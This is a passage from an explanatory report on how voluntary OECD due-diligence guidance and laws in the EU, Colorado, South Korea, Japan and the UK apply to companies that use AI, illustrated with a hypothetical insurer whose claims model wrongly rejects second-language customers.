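| Screening job applicants | Passes over qualified people from some groups | High: a lost chance of a job | Up to 2,000 applicants a year | Rarely, once someone else has the job | Unknown: nobody has tested it | 2 |
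| Drafting marketing emails | Misdescribes what a policy covers | Low to medium | Up to 200,000 customers | Usually, with a correction | Low: staff check each email | 3 |

The insurer deals with the emails last, even though they reach by far the most people. The order of the other two is more debatable, because a lost job is harder to restore than lost money. The insurer starts with claims because it knows that harm is happening there, and it schedules a test of the hiring software for the following month.

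The insurer also has to assess its involvement in the harm. When its staff read the rejected claims, they find that the insurer instructed the model to reject vague or inconsistent accounts. Second-language customers tend to write shorter accounts, which the model often classifies as vague. The insurer wrote the instructions and sent the rejection letters, so it is causing the harm.

It is less clear whether the developer contributes, but the insurer's responsibility is the same either way. If the developer sold a general model and warned against using it to reject insurance claims without human review, it looks like the developer in the OECD's academic example. If it advertised the model for automatic rejections and knew that the model misread second-language writing, the case that it contributes would be much stronger.

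The insurer asks the developer for its test results and receives a link to public documentation that doesn't mention insurance claims. As one customer among thousands, the insurer has little leverage. The OECD suggests that companies in this position act together, for instance through an industry association, within the limits of competition law. An insurer that holds shares in the developer could also raise the matter as an investor. Ending the relationship is a last resort, and the OECD concedes that leaving a developer of general-purpose models may be difficult or impossible because there are so few of them. But the insurer doesn't need anyone's agreement to stop using the model to reject claims.

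It does so for Step 3. From that day, every claim that the model would reject goes to an adjuster. About 9,000 of these 10,800 or so claims a year are invalid, and 1,800 are valid. At 20 minutes each, they take 3,600 hours, roughly the work of two full-time adjusters. The insurer also rewrites its instructions so that a vague account leads to a phone call, and discusses the extra work with the adjusters and their union.

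Three months later, the insurer repeats the test for Step 4. The new process has wrongly rejected 12 of 500 valid claims from second-language customers (2.4%) and 9 of 500 from other customers (1.8%). This is a big improvement, and the gap is now below the threshold. But the sample is too small to rule out a true gap of slightly more than two points, so the insurer keeps testing every quarter and combines the results. The OECD calls due diligence a standard of improvement, not perfection, but it expects targets with dates, so the insurer aims to have both rates below 2% within a year.

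For Step 5, the company writes to the affected customers and publishes the error rates, the changes it made and its target. It does not have to reveal trade secrets such as the full instructions to the model.

For Step 6, the insurer reopens all of the past year's 10,800 rejections rather than waiting for complaints, because customers who struggled to describe a leaking roof in a second language are probably among the least likely to write an appeal. It pays the valid claims with interest, covers costs such as a hotel room during a delayed repair, and apologises. If the adjusters find all 1,800 valid claims, the insurer pays the €3.6 million it owed from the start, plus the interest and other costs.

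Three quarters of the customers the insurer repays are not second-language customers. If the insurer considered only the gap between the two groups' rates, it could meet its threshold by wrongly rejecting 9% of everyone's valid claims, which would hurt another 2,700 people a year. Under the OECD's approach, each wrongly rejected claim is a harm in itself, so the insurer needs to monitor both rates as well as the difference between them.

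The insurer in this example can make a clean comparison because it knows which language its customers prefer. It may have no records of their ethnicity or religion, and would then have to rely more on complaints, outside researchers and conversations with the communities concerned. The OECD recommends all of these, but none gives as clean a comparison.

### How much latitude companies have

The OECD describes its framework as voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking any law, unless a law requires the same thing. The OECD also warns companies not to treat the framework as a blueprint for legal compliance.

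The OECD's guidance is much less detailed for companies that use AI than for those that develop it. It gives 44 examples specifically for Group 2, the companies that design, build, release or run AI systems, and four specifically for Group 3, the users. Users share two more with suppliers of inputs, and another 59 apply to all three groups. A hospital that uses AI therefore has plenty to work with, but most of it is general advice about policies, suppliers and reporting. The OECD's examples of causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it all describe what a developer did, and users appear only as the developer's customers.

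Companies that use AI may also rank it below their other risks, which is often sensible. A clothing retailer that discovers forced labour at a cotton supplier should deal with that before it tests the software that writes its product descriptions. But an insurer could use the same freedom to put off checking an awkward claims system for years. As a safeguard, the OECD says a company should have a credible way of setting priorities and be open about its criteria, though this only helps if someone outside the company looks at them.

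The OECD gives small companies further latitude. It still expects them to carry out due diligence, but in proportion to their size, their involvement and the severity of the harm. Harm to a customer is no less severe because the company is small. The OECD encourages small companies to pool resources through industry initiatives, and larger companies to help smaller partners. A broker with eight employees could hardly have adjusters re-decide a thousand claims, but it could read 30 rejection letters and ask whether it would have sent them.

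### Should the OECD have listed the risks?

The guidance does not list the harms AI can cause. The OECD calls this approach "risk-agnostic", and it disappointed some of the groups that advised on the text.

OECD Watch, which represents civil society in the OECD's work on the Guidelines, criticised the guidance for not listing, with examples, AI's effects on human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also wanted the OECD to address the use of AI by governments, especially repressive ones, and to say openly where other AI standards fall short on remedies and on involving the people affected. But it valued the six steps, which cover matters that many parallel laws and standards miss.

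Trade unions were harsher. In a statement titled *'Risk-agnostic' approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, TUAC, the unions' advisory committee to the OECD, calls the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information". TUAC says it does not mention AI's risks to workers or acknowledge that companies have used AI to undermine freedom of association. This goes too far, since the warehouse case is about AI being used to undermine that freedom, and the OECD includes the management of workers among its high-risk uses. TUAC makes a better point when it says the guidance does not acknowledge collective bargaining as a way to regulate AI. More than 70 employers had made commitments on collective bargaining in their Paris pledge a year earlier.

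The OECD made this choice because it wanted the guidance to "remain evergreen" while knowledge of AI's risks changes, and because it expects each company to identify the risks that matter in its own circumstances. Abelson and Bijelic add that countries define risk management differently, and that companies already face a growing number of frameworks. The OECD therefore links each step to related provisions in other frameworks, so that a company can reuse work it has done under them. It also planned an online tool with examples of particular uses, and expected to launch it in mid-2026.

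The flexible approach works quite well for a large insurer. A general list of AI risks would probably have included discrimination but not short accounts of leaking roofs, which the insurer could find only in its own files. But a company with no AI specialists may not know what to look for. The critics are right that worked cases would help such companies, and the OECD could add them without claiming that the list was complete. The cases would also make it harder for a company to say that it could not have known about a risk.

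### Taking a complaint to a National Contact Point

Complaints that a company has ignored the Guidelines go to National Contact Points (NCPs). Their network covers 52 countries, according to ERI's *OECD Annual Report on National Contact Point Activity in 2025* (2026). The person who complains can live anywhere and does not need to be a victim. The UK NCP's *Initial assessment* (2025) of a trade union's complaint about a British bank explains that the NCP of the country where the problem arose normally takes the case.

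The NCP first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. The UK NCP's *Initial assessment* (2026) of a climate charity's complaint against Virgin Atlantic states that this decision is not a verdict on the company. If the case goes ahead, mediation requires both sides' agreement. After its final statement, the NCP may follow up on what the company did.

Few people use the system. According to the OECD's *Guide for National Contact Points on Coordination when Handling Specific Instances*, NCPs received just over 400 complaints worldwide between 2000 and 2017, or about two dozen a year. The OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026) shows that NCPs brought more companies to mediation than in previous years, but that a smaller share of cases ended in agreement and some offices still lacked resources. An insurer's customers may therefore have their complaints handled better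 in one country than in another.

No complaint about a company's use of AI is well known, and there may not have been one yet. The new guidance could make such complaints easier. The OECD says the guidance can inform NCPs' decisions, and OECD Watch encourages campaigners to cite it when they complain about harm from AI.

Suppose a consumer group wants to bring a case against the insurer before the insurer has tested anything. OECD Watch's *National Contact Point complaints* (2024), a guide to the procedure, advises complainants to check that the Guidelines apply and to collect evidence for their strongest claims. The group has perhaps 40 rejection letters from second-language customers. Only the insurer has the other 60,000 files, so the group can't show that the model treats these customers worse than other people. But it can complain that the insurer never made the comparison, which is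 itself a failure of due diligence. The insurer would then have to produce its figures or explain why it has none.

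## When does the law turn these expectations into duties?

An insurer that ignores the OECD's guidance risks a fine only where the law imposes similar duties on companies that use AI. The European Union has gone furthest in creating such duties, but in July 2026 it postponed the most important ones until December 2027. Colorado repealed the nearest American equivalent before it took effect. Even the postponed EU duties won't cover software that sorts home insurance claims.

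### A treaty that lets each state decide about companies

Unlike the summit declarations, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights. States that join must put into practice principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. They must also offer remedies to people whose rights AI has violated and set up a framework for managing AI's risks.

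The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a firm that assesses benefit claims for a ministry. A state must also address the risks of other companies' AI activities, but it can choose whether to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to those companies or take other measures that fit the Convention's purpose.

States have made different choices about how to cover private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any. The EU will apply the principles to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI, which includes banks and hospitals that use it. But the treaty adds little for companies that use AI in the EU, because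 the EU will implement it mainly through the AI Act, which is already law.

A government that joins the Convention can't simply leave companies alone, as it could under any summit declaration. But the Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU's ratification doesn't count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The United Kingdom, the United States and Japan have signed, and South Korea has not.

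### Who is a deployer under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act defines a "deployer" as any person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. There is no minimum size, so a dental clinic that uses one AI tool is a deployer. An insurer in Zurich that uses AI to score claims for customers in Austria is also a deployer, because the Act covers companies outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU.

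According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company whose employees type questions into an AI system is the deployer, and the employees are not separate deployers. The company also remains the deployer if contractors run the system for it under its control.

Most of a deployer's duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes screening job applicants, scoring people's credit, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance, but not handling home insurance claims.

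The insurer that worked through the OECD's six steps knew its claims system was doing harm, and nobody had tested its hiring software. Yet the AI Act classes only the hiring software as high-risk. A fixed list makes it easier for companies to know which rules apply to them, but unlike the OECD's process, it can't take account of where the harm is occurring.

The insurer may not reject valid claims, because it has a contract with each policyholder. EU data protection law also restricts important decisions that software makes alone. If a company may automate such a decision because it is necessary for a contract, the customer can generally demand human review.

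### The EU duties that already apply

Since February 2025, Article 4 has required every deployer to attend to its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to use AI with some understanding of it. It originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level. The European Commission wanted to remove this duty from companies and ask governments to promote literacy instead. Legislators kept the duty but weakened it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An insurer could probably comply by giving its adjusters a sensible training course.

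Article 5 bans some uses of AI. An employer may not use it to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This would probably outlaw part of the warehouse system in the OECD's example, which used cameras to detect signs of aggression in workers. Inferring workers' moods from emails alone appears to fall outside the ban, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data. On 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

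Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives the duty to announce a chatbot to the provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A retailer that buys a chatbot can therefore expect the vendor to have built in the notice. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or sort them into categories by biometric data. They must also label two kinds of content:

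- **Deepfakes**, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video that people could take for real. The Commission includes people and events that could plausibly exist, so an advertisement with an invented customer praising her insurer might need a label. The company can't rely on a machine-readable mark that the provider embedded, because viewers can't see it.
- **Published text on matters of public interest**, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A hospital that publishes AI-written advice on influenza must label it if staff have only corrected the spelling.

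The omnibus also removed an obstacle to testing for bias. The insurer in the earlier example could compare customers by language, but it had no records of their ethnicity. The new Article 4a allows a deployer, as an exception, to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, whether or not the system is high-risk. The deployer must show that other data would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, delete it afterwards and not share it with anyone. Legislators added that this permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

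### What deployers of high-risk systems must do from December 2027

Article 26 contains the main duties of companies that use high-risk AI. The omnibus delayed them but left their wording alone. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a private company must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
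- make sure that the data it enters is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work
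- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

An employer that screens applicants with AI would have to do all of this. It is less clear whether the employer must also compare how often the software rejects different groups, because it has to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the vendor's manual calls for a quarterly comparison, the comparison becomes part of the employer's legal duty, but if the manual doesn't mention one, the employer can argue that the law doesn't require it.

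The reporting rule could also discourage companies from looking for problems. A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so an employer that finds discrimination may have to report itself. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent companies from deliberately staying ignorant, but the Act treats banks and other financial institutions as meeting that duty if they follow the governance rules of financial services law.

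Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services, so a private hospital that uses AI to triage emergency patients would have to do the assessment. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the authorities. The omnibus lets companies refer to a data protection assessment they have already done.

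Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can also demand that the employer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. UNESCO recommended something similar in 2021, but it also called for a staff member who can correct the result, which Article 86 does not require.

| Article | What a corporate user must do | Applies from | Maximum fine in the Act |
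|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | None specified |
| 5 | Avoid banned uses | 2 February 2025; new bans since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| 50 | Give notice of emotion recognition and biometric sorting; label certain content | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| 26 | Oversee, monitor, keep logs, inform people | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
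| 27 | Assess effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 | None specified |

The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for breaching Article 26, and a recruitment agency with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. Member states may set their own penalties for breaches of Articles 4 and 27.

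Legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. This is a good reason to give providers more time, since they need the standards to design and test their systems, but a weaker reason to delay the duties of companies that use AI. An employer can name a competent person to oversee its hiring software without a European standard, although it does need decent instructions from the vendor.

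Some systems may escape these duties for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the omnibus extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. If a vendor first sells a hiring system in June 2027 and an employer buys a copy with the same design in 2029, neither company has to meet the high-risk duties. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many products, but vendors and their customers can dispute which changes are "significant".

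### How a customer becomes a provider

A company that uses AI can also take on a provider's much heavier duties. Under Article 25, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article in its current form.

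The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the insurer's personnel department takes a general-purpose chatbot and instructs it to rank job applications. The insurer has arguably given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. If so, it would count as a provider and have to run a quality management system, write technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment and register it. The EU has told the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which may settle such cases.

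The original provider then has to help. The omnibus specifies that it must supply documentation, known limitations and access for testing, and adds a fine for refusing. But a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to help, so a chatbot's developer can avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms. The insurer would then have a provider's duties for a model it cannot inspect.

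### Colorado: from prevention to explanation

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given companies that use AI duties much closer to the OECD's. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes its broad governance framework for organisations that deploy high-risk systems. They would have had to assess the impact of those systems and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), work to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts that a federal lawsuit challenged it and that the state's attorney general promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to wider worries about overregulation, which also lay behind the Trump administration's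 efforts against state AI laws and the EU's delay.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It covers automated technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that companies will have to disclose their use of this technology, explain unfavourable outcomes, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the developer xAI could delay it.

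These rights help people who know that something has gone wrong. They are much less useful for revealing patterns of discrimination, because each customer sees only their own rejection letter. The 2024 law would have required companies to look for such patterns in the systems it covered, but the new law does not.

Enforcement is also narrow. Only the attorney general, not individuals, can bring cases, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. EPIC also complains that many likely users of the technology are exempt. But Consumer Finance Monitor points out that legislators removed some exemptions for federally regulated companies, so the new law covers more of the financial industry than the old one did.

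Colorado insurers must also follow an older law, from 2021, that forbids them to use outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate, for example by race. The law covers claims management as well as pricing. Regulators apply it to one type of insurance at a time, beginning with life insurance in 2023.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes duties on AI business operators, which are companies that develop and supply AI or offer products and services based on other companies' AI. A firm that uses AI only internally, such as a retailer that forecasts demand with it, is normally a "user" under the Act and has no such duties. If the retailer also gives its customers a generative chatbot, it becomes an operator and must tell them in advance that the service uses AI.

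Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must also manage risks, explain results where technically possible and provide human oversight. These duties fit companies that sell AI services better than companies that use AI to judge people. An employer that buys screening software is arguably just the vendor's user, although its applicants bear the risk. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year.

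Japan's rules cover companies that use AI but require little of them. Under the AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies that use AI in their business should try to become more efficient with it and must cooperate with government policy. The Act has no fines, but the government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024, are more useful to a hospital or a bank. Under these voluntary guidelines, business users should keep to the use that the provider intended, watch for bias in what they enter, protect personal data and inform the people affected.

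In 2023 the UK government chose to rely on existing regulators and gave them five principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. The principles create no duties for companies, but the laws that the regulators enforce do. An insurer's customers may be better off under this approach than under the EU's list, because the UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. An insurer whose software rejects 1,800 valid claims is probably breaking those rules, whether or not the software is considered AI. The drawback is that the rules concern the outcome, so the insurer has to work out for itself how to supervise the system.

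| Law or approach | Which corporate users it covers | Their main duties | Penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All professional users, with most duties for high-risk uses | Literacy, labels, oversight, monitoring, logs, information | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches; €35 million or 7% for banned uses | Partly; most high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
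| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Those that offer AI-based products or services; generally not internal users | Notice; risk management and oversight for high-impact AI | Up to 30 million won | Yes, with a grace period for fines |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Those that use automated technology in consequential decisions, with exemptions | Disclosure, explanation, correction, human review | Action by the attorney general only | No; due on 1 January 2027 |
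| Japan, AI Promotion Act and business guidelines | All business users | Cooperation with government; voluntary good practice | None | Yes |
| United Kingdom, existing regulators | All companies within each regulator's field | Existing rules on data, equality, finance, safety and so on | Depends on the law; up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover for data protection | Yes; the AI principles are not law |

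### Laws that make due diligence compulsory

Some companies have a legal duty of due diligence that is not specific to AI. Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, turns a recommendation into law in the most direct way, by requiring larger companies to carry out due diligence in line with the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Act covers human rights and decent working conditions in a company's own operations, its supply chain and its business partners. A Norwegian retailer would therefore probably have to ask who labelled the data behind its chatbot, much as it asks who produced the goods it sells.

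France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" since 2017, and Germany has had a supply chain law since 2023. The EU's directive on corporate due diligence draws on the OECD Guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles, but legislators cut it back sharply in early 2026. From July 2029 it will apply to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, so most banks, hospitals and retailers are far too small to be covered. Fines can reach 3% of turnover.

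These laws could require a very large insurer to examine the companies behind its AI. They are less certain to cover its own claims decisions, because the rights they list mostly concern matters such as forced labour, working conditions and discrimination at work. The hiring software fits these laws better, as it does the AI Act.

### Did the declarations lead to these laws?

None of these AI laws bases a company's duties on a summit declaration, and the most important duties are older than the summits. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. That draft already required users of high-risk systems to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The EU did later take the Act's definition of an AI system almost word for word from an OECD text.

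Japan and the United Kingdom drew more on international principles. The Japanese guidelines build on the OECD's principles and include the G7's Hiroshima principles. The British government said that its five principles reflect those of the OECD. But neither the Japanese guidelines nor the British principles are binding. Lawmakers who imposed binding duties on companies that use AI mostly wrote those duties themselves rather than taking them from international declarations.

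Colorado's 2024 law directed companies towards recognised frameworks for managing AI risk, including ISO/IEC 42001, which the G7's toolkit recommends to small businesses. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international technical standard, not a declaration. Legislators dropped the law's requirement for risk programmes in 2026.

### Three indirect routes into law

A voluntary text can still affect a company's legal position if a court or regulator uses it to judge what the company did. In a negligence case, for example, a judge asks what a careful company would have done, and can consult voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care.

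Courts have used this route outside AI. In 2021 the District Court of The Hague relied partly on the UN Guiding Principles when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. In 2024 the appeal court agreed that Shell had a duty of care on climate change, but cancelled the order because it found no agreed percentage for an individual company. An insurer's customers could face the same difficulty. A court might accept, based on the OECD's guidance, that the insurer should have looked for unequal treatment, but have no standard for how large a difference in treatment is unlawful.

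Legislators can themselves give voluntary guidance legal effect. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, or another recognised framework. A court would have to decide whether the OECD's guidance qualifies as one. This route has so far only been argued for in the case of the summit declarations and the Hiroshima code, which Habuka and Socol de la Osa expect courts to consider.

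Supply contracts already bind many companies that use AI, though mostly to the developer's own rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in several fields, including insurance. An insurer that let OpenAI's model reject home insurance claims without human review would breach that contract, even though the AI Act doesn't treat such a system as high-risk. But usually only OpenAI, not the policyholder, could enforce the rule, for instance by cutting off the insurer's access.

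Public buyers can use their contracts in the same way. The European Commission has published model clauses for them, including a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. These clauses follow the AI Act rather than the declarations. A ministry could also require its contractors to follow the OECD's six steps, but this is still more a suggestion than a common practice.

Rules against misleading statements apply when a company makes a public promise and doesn't keep it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission used such rules against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay $400,000 in total over allegedly false statements about their use of AI. In the EU, breaking a code of conduct that a trader has publicly said it follows can count as misleading consumers, if the commitment is firm and verifiable.

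That condition rules out most of what companies could take from the declarations. A company that says "We support the Bletchley Declaration" has promised nothing that anyone could check. But if an insurer says "We follow the OECD's guidance and test our claims system every quarter" and never runs the tests, it could be in legal trouble. Regulators have not yet built a well-known case on an AI pledge of this sort, so it is not settled that the law applies to corporate users in this way. A cautious insurer could also avoid the risk by deleting the sentence from its website, which is easier than starting the tests.

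## What do companies that use AI do in practice?

Outsiders learn about a company's use of AI mostly from what the company publishes, or from what journalists find out after something has gone wrong. Many large companies publish an AI strategy and say that their board oversees it. Far fewer say that they keep a register of their AI systems or require a person to oversee them. No study appears to show that an international declaration changed any of this.

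### How many companies use AI

Statistical offices have the most reliable figures on adoption. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share was 13.5% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2021. In 2025 it ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language, for example when an insurer uses a model to analyse claims.

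Consultancies report much higher adoption. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of companies used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. The surveys probably differ mostly because they asked different companies, since Eurostat also includes small businesses. Financial firms are closer to McKinsey's figure. In a foreword to the same report, Eva Cairns of the pension provider Scottish Widows says that 75% of UK financial firms use AI.

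None of these figures measures safety. Eurostat's 20% is the share of EU businesses that use AI, whether or not they have tested their systems carefully.

### What nearly 3,000 companies disclose

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conducted the largest study of how companies govern AI. They examined 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, including 1,279 in Asia, 802 in Europe (including the UK) and 600 in North America. They gave more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, and within each sector they favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. About 88% of the sample is outside the information technology sector, so most of the companies probably use AI rather than develop it, but the headline figures also include developers.

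A language model searched each company's annual reports, policies and webpages for explicit statements about AI. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and anything ambiguous counted as "insufficient information". Companies could then correct or add to their results, though only 14 are thanked in the report for actively sharing their practices.

The table shows the share of the 2,972 companies that disclosed each practice, and which step of the OECD's due diligence process the practice roughly fits.

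| Practice disclosed | Share of companies | OECD step |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1 |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% | 1 |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% | 1 |
| At least one kind of impact assessment for AI | 28% | 2 |
| Ability to trace ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% | 1 |
| Policies to limit AI's harm to workers | 14% | 3 |
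| Use of a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 1 |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 3 |
| Controls against bias | 9% | 3 |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% | 2 |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% | 1 |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% | 1 |

(The report also gives 28.7% for the use of a framework in one place. But it says that nearly nine in ten companies commit to none, which fits only the 13%.)

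Only about 80 of the 2,972 companies say they have a formal register of models, though others may keep a simpler list or a register they don't mention. This is perhaps the most worrying figure, because a company needs a list of its AI before it can decide what to check. The insurer that worked through the OECD's steps began with such a list.

Impact assessments are more common, but they are mostly about data. About 18% of companies report a data protection assessment, which might not cover whether an insurer rejects valid claims. Safeguards are also weak in hiring. Of the 447 companies that say they use AI in human resources, 7.4%, or about 33, say they consult the staff responsible for diversity about AI projects.

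Larger companies are more likely to report an AI strategy. The share is 60% among companies worth at least $50 billion and 33% among those worth less than $2 billion. But a company worth $1 billion is not a small business, so the study offers little evidence about dental clinics and corner shops. ISED heard at the G7 workshop that such businesses often lack the expertise to apply international principles.

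### Having a policy and applying it

Fewer companies report practices that are closer to daily work. While 31% of the companies say they prepare employees for working with AI, 12% describe structured training across the organisation, and 8.1% publish figures on participation or results. Only 9% say they have controls for bias, and 2% of that group, about five of the 2,972 companies, mention a third-party audit.

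Even a detailed policy does not show that a company follows it. Suppose that two insurers both publish a rule that an adjuster must review every claim the model flags for rejection. At each company, the model flags 10,800 claims a year, 1,800 of them wrongly. Adjusters at the first insurer overturn 1,700 of these errors, while adjusters at the second overturn 12 because they have stopped reading the files. The study would give both companies the same score, and a customer who read both websites would also rate them the same.

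It would also be a mistake to treat a company's silence as proof of inaction, as the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO accept. A hospital may test every AI tool it buys and publish nothing, because publishing would only invite questions. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, a 2026 study of AI incidents, distinguishes between documented compliance, an absence of evidence and a breach that a court has established. Nearly all the gaps in the table are an absence of evidence.

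The Canadian telephone company TELUS, which both uses and develops AI, has publicly committed not to generate images of Indigenous Peoples with AI. This commitment is easier to check than a general promise to use AI fairly, because a single such image in the company's advertising would show that TELUS had broken it.

### Who reports under the G7's Hiroshima framework

In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary framework for organisations to report on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. It was originally meant for developers, and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still describes the participants as organisations "developing advanced AI systems". According to the OECD's current page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the framework is open to "developers, deployers, and providers" from across the AI value chain.

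The change came with version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Because developers have their own categories, "deployer" most likely means an organisation that uses AI in its work. A bank or hospital that uses advanced AI is therefore now part of the stated audience.

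By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published only 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from 44 organisations. The OECD lists the organisations' names and countries but not their roles, so the count below groups them by main business. The count is approximate because little is known about several of the organisations, which are tiny firms.

| Main business | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
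| AI, other software, IT services or advice on AI | About 33 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Salesforce, Infosys |
| Telecommunications | 5 | KDDI, NTT, SoftBank, TELUS |
| Other | 6 | RATP, Fayston Preparatory School, Rakuten, Malt |

Only two of the 44 look like plain corporate users: RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston, a school in South Korea. Most of the others outside the first row are mixed cases, such as Rakuten, an online retailer that also builds its own language models. Even if all 11 outside the first row counted as corporate users, developers and other technology firms would still make up three quarters of the total. The list includes no recognisable bank, insurer or hospital.

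Version 2.0 may have helped a little. Nineteen organisations, including RATP, reported for the first time in 2026. Ten of them are French, and France held the G7 presidency that year, so a government's efforts to recruit companies may matter as much as the design of the form. More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to report under the new version, but by the end of November only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. The fashion retailer Zalando, one of the few corporate users to make the pledge, did not have one.

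The reports are also unverified. Under the pilot's rules, the OECD checks that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It can remove an organisation whose report is found to be inaccurate, but it doesn't look for inaccuracies. An insurer's report would therefore give customers only the insurer's own account of what it does, which is still more than most insurers give them now.

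### Whose AI was it when something went wrong?

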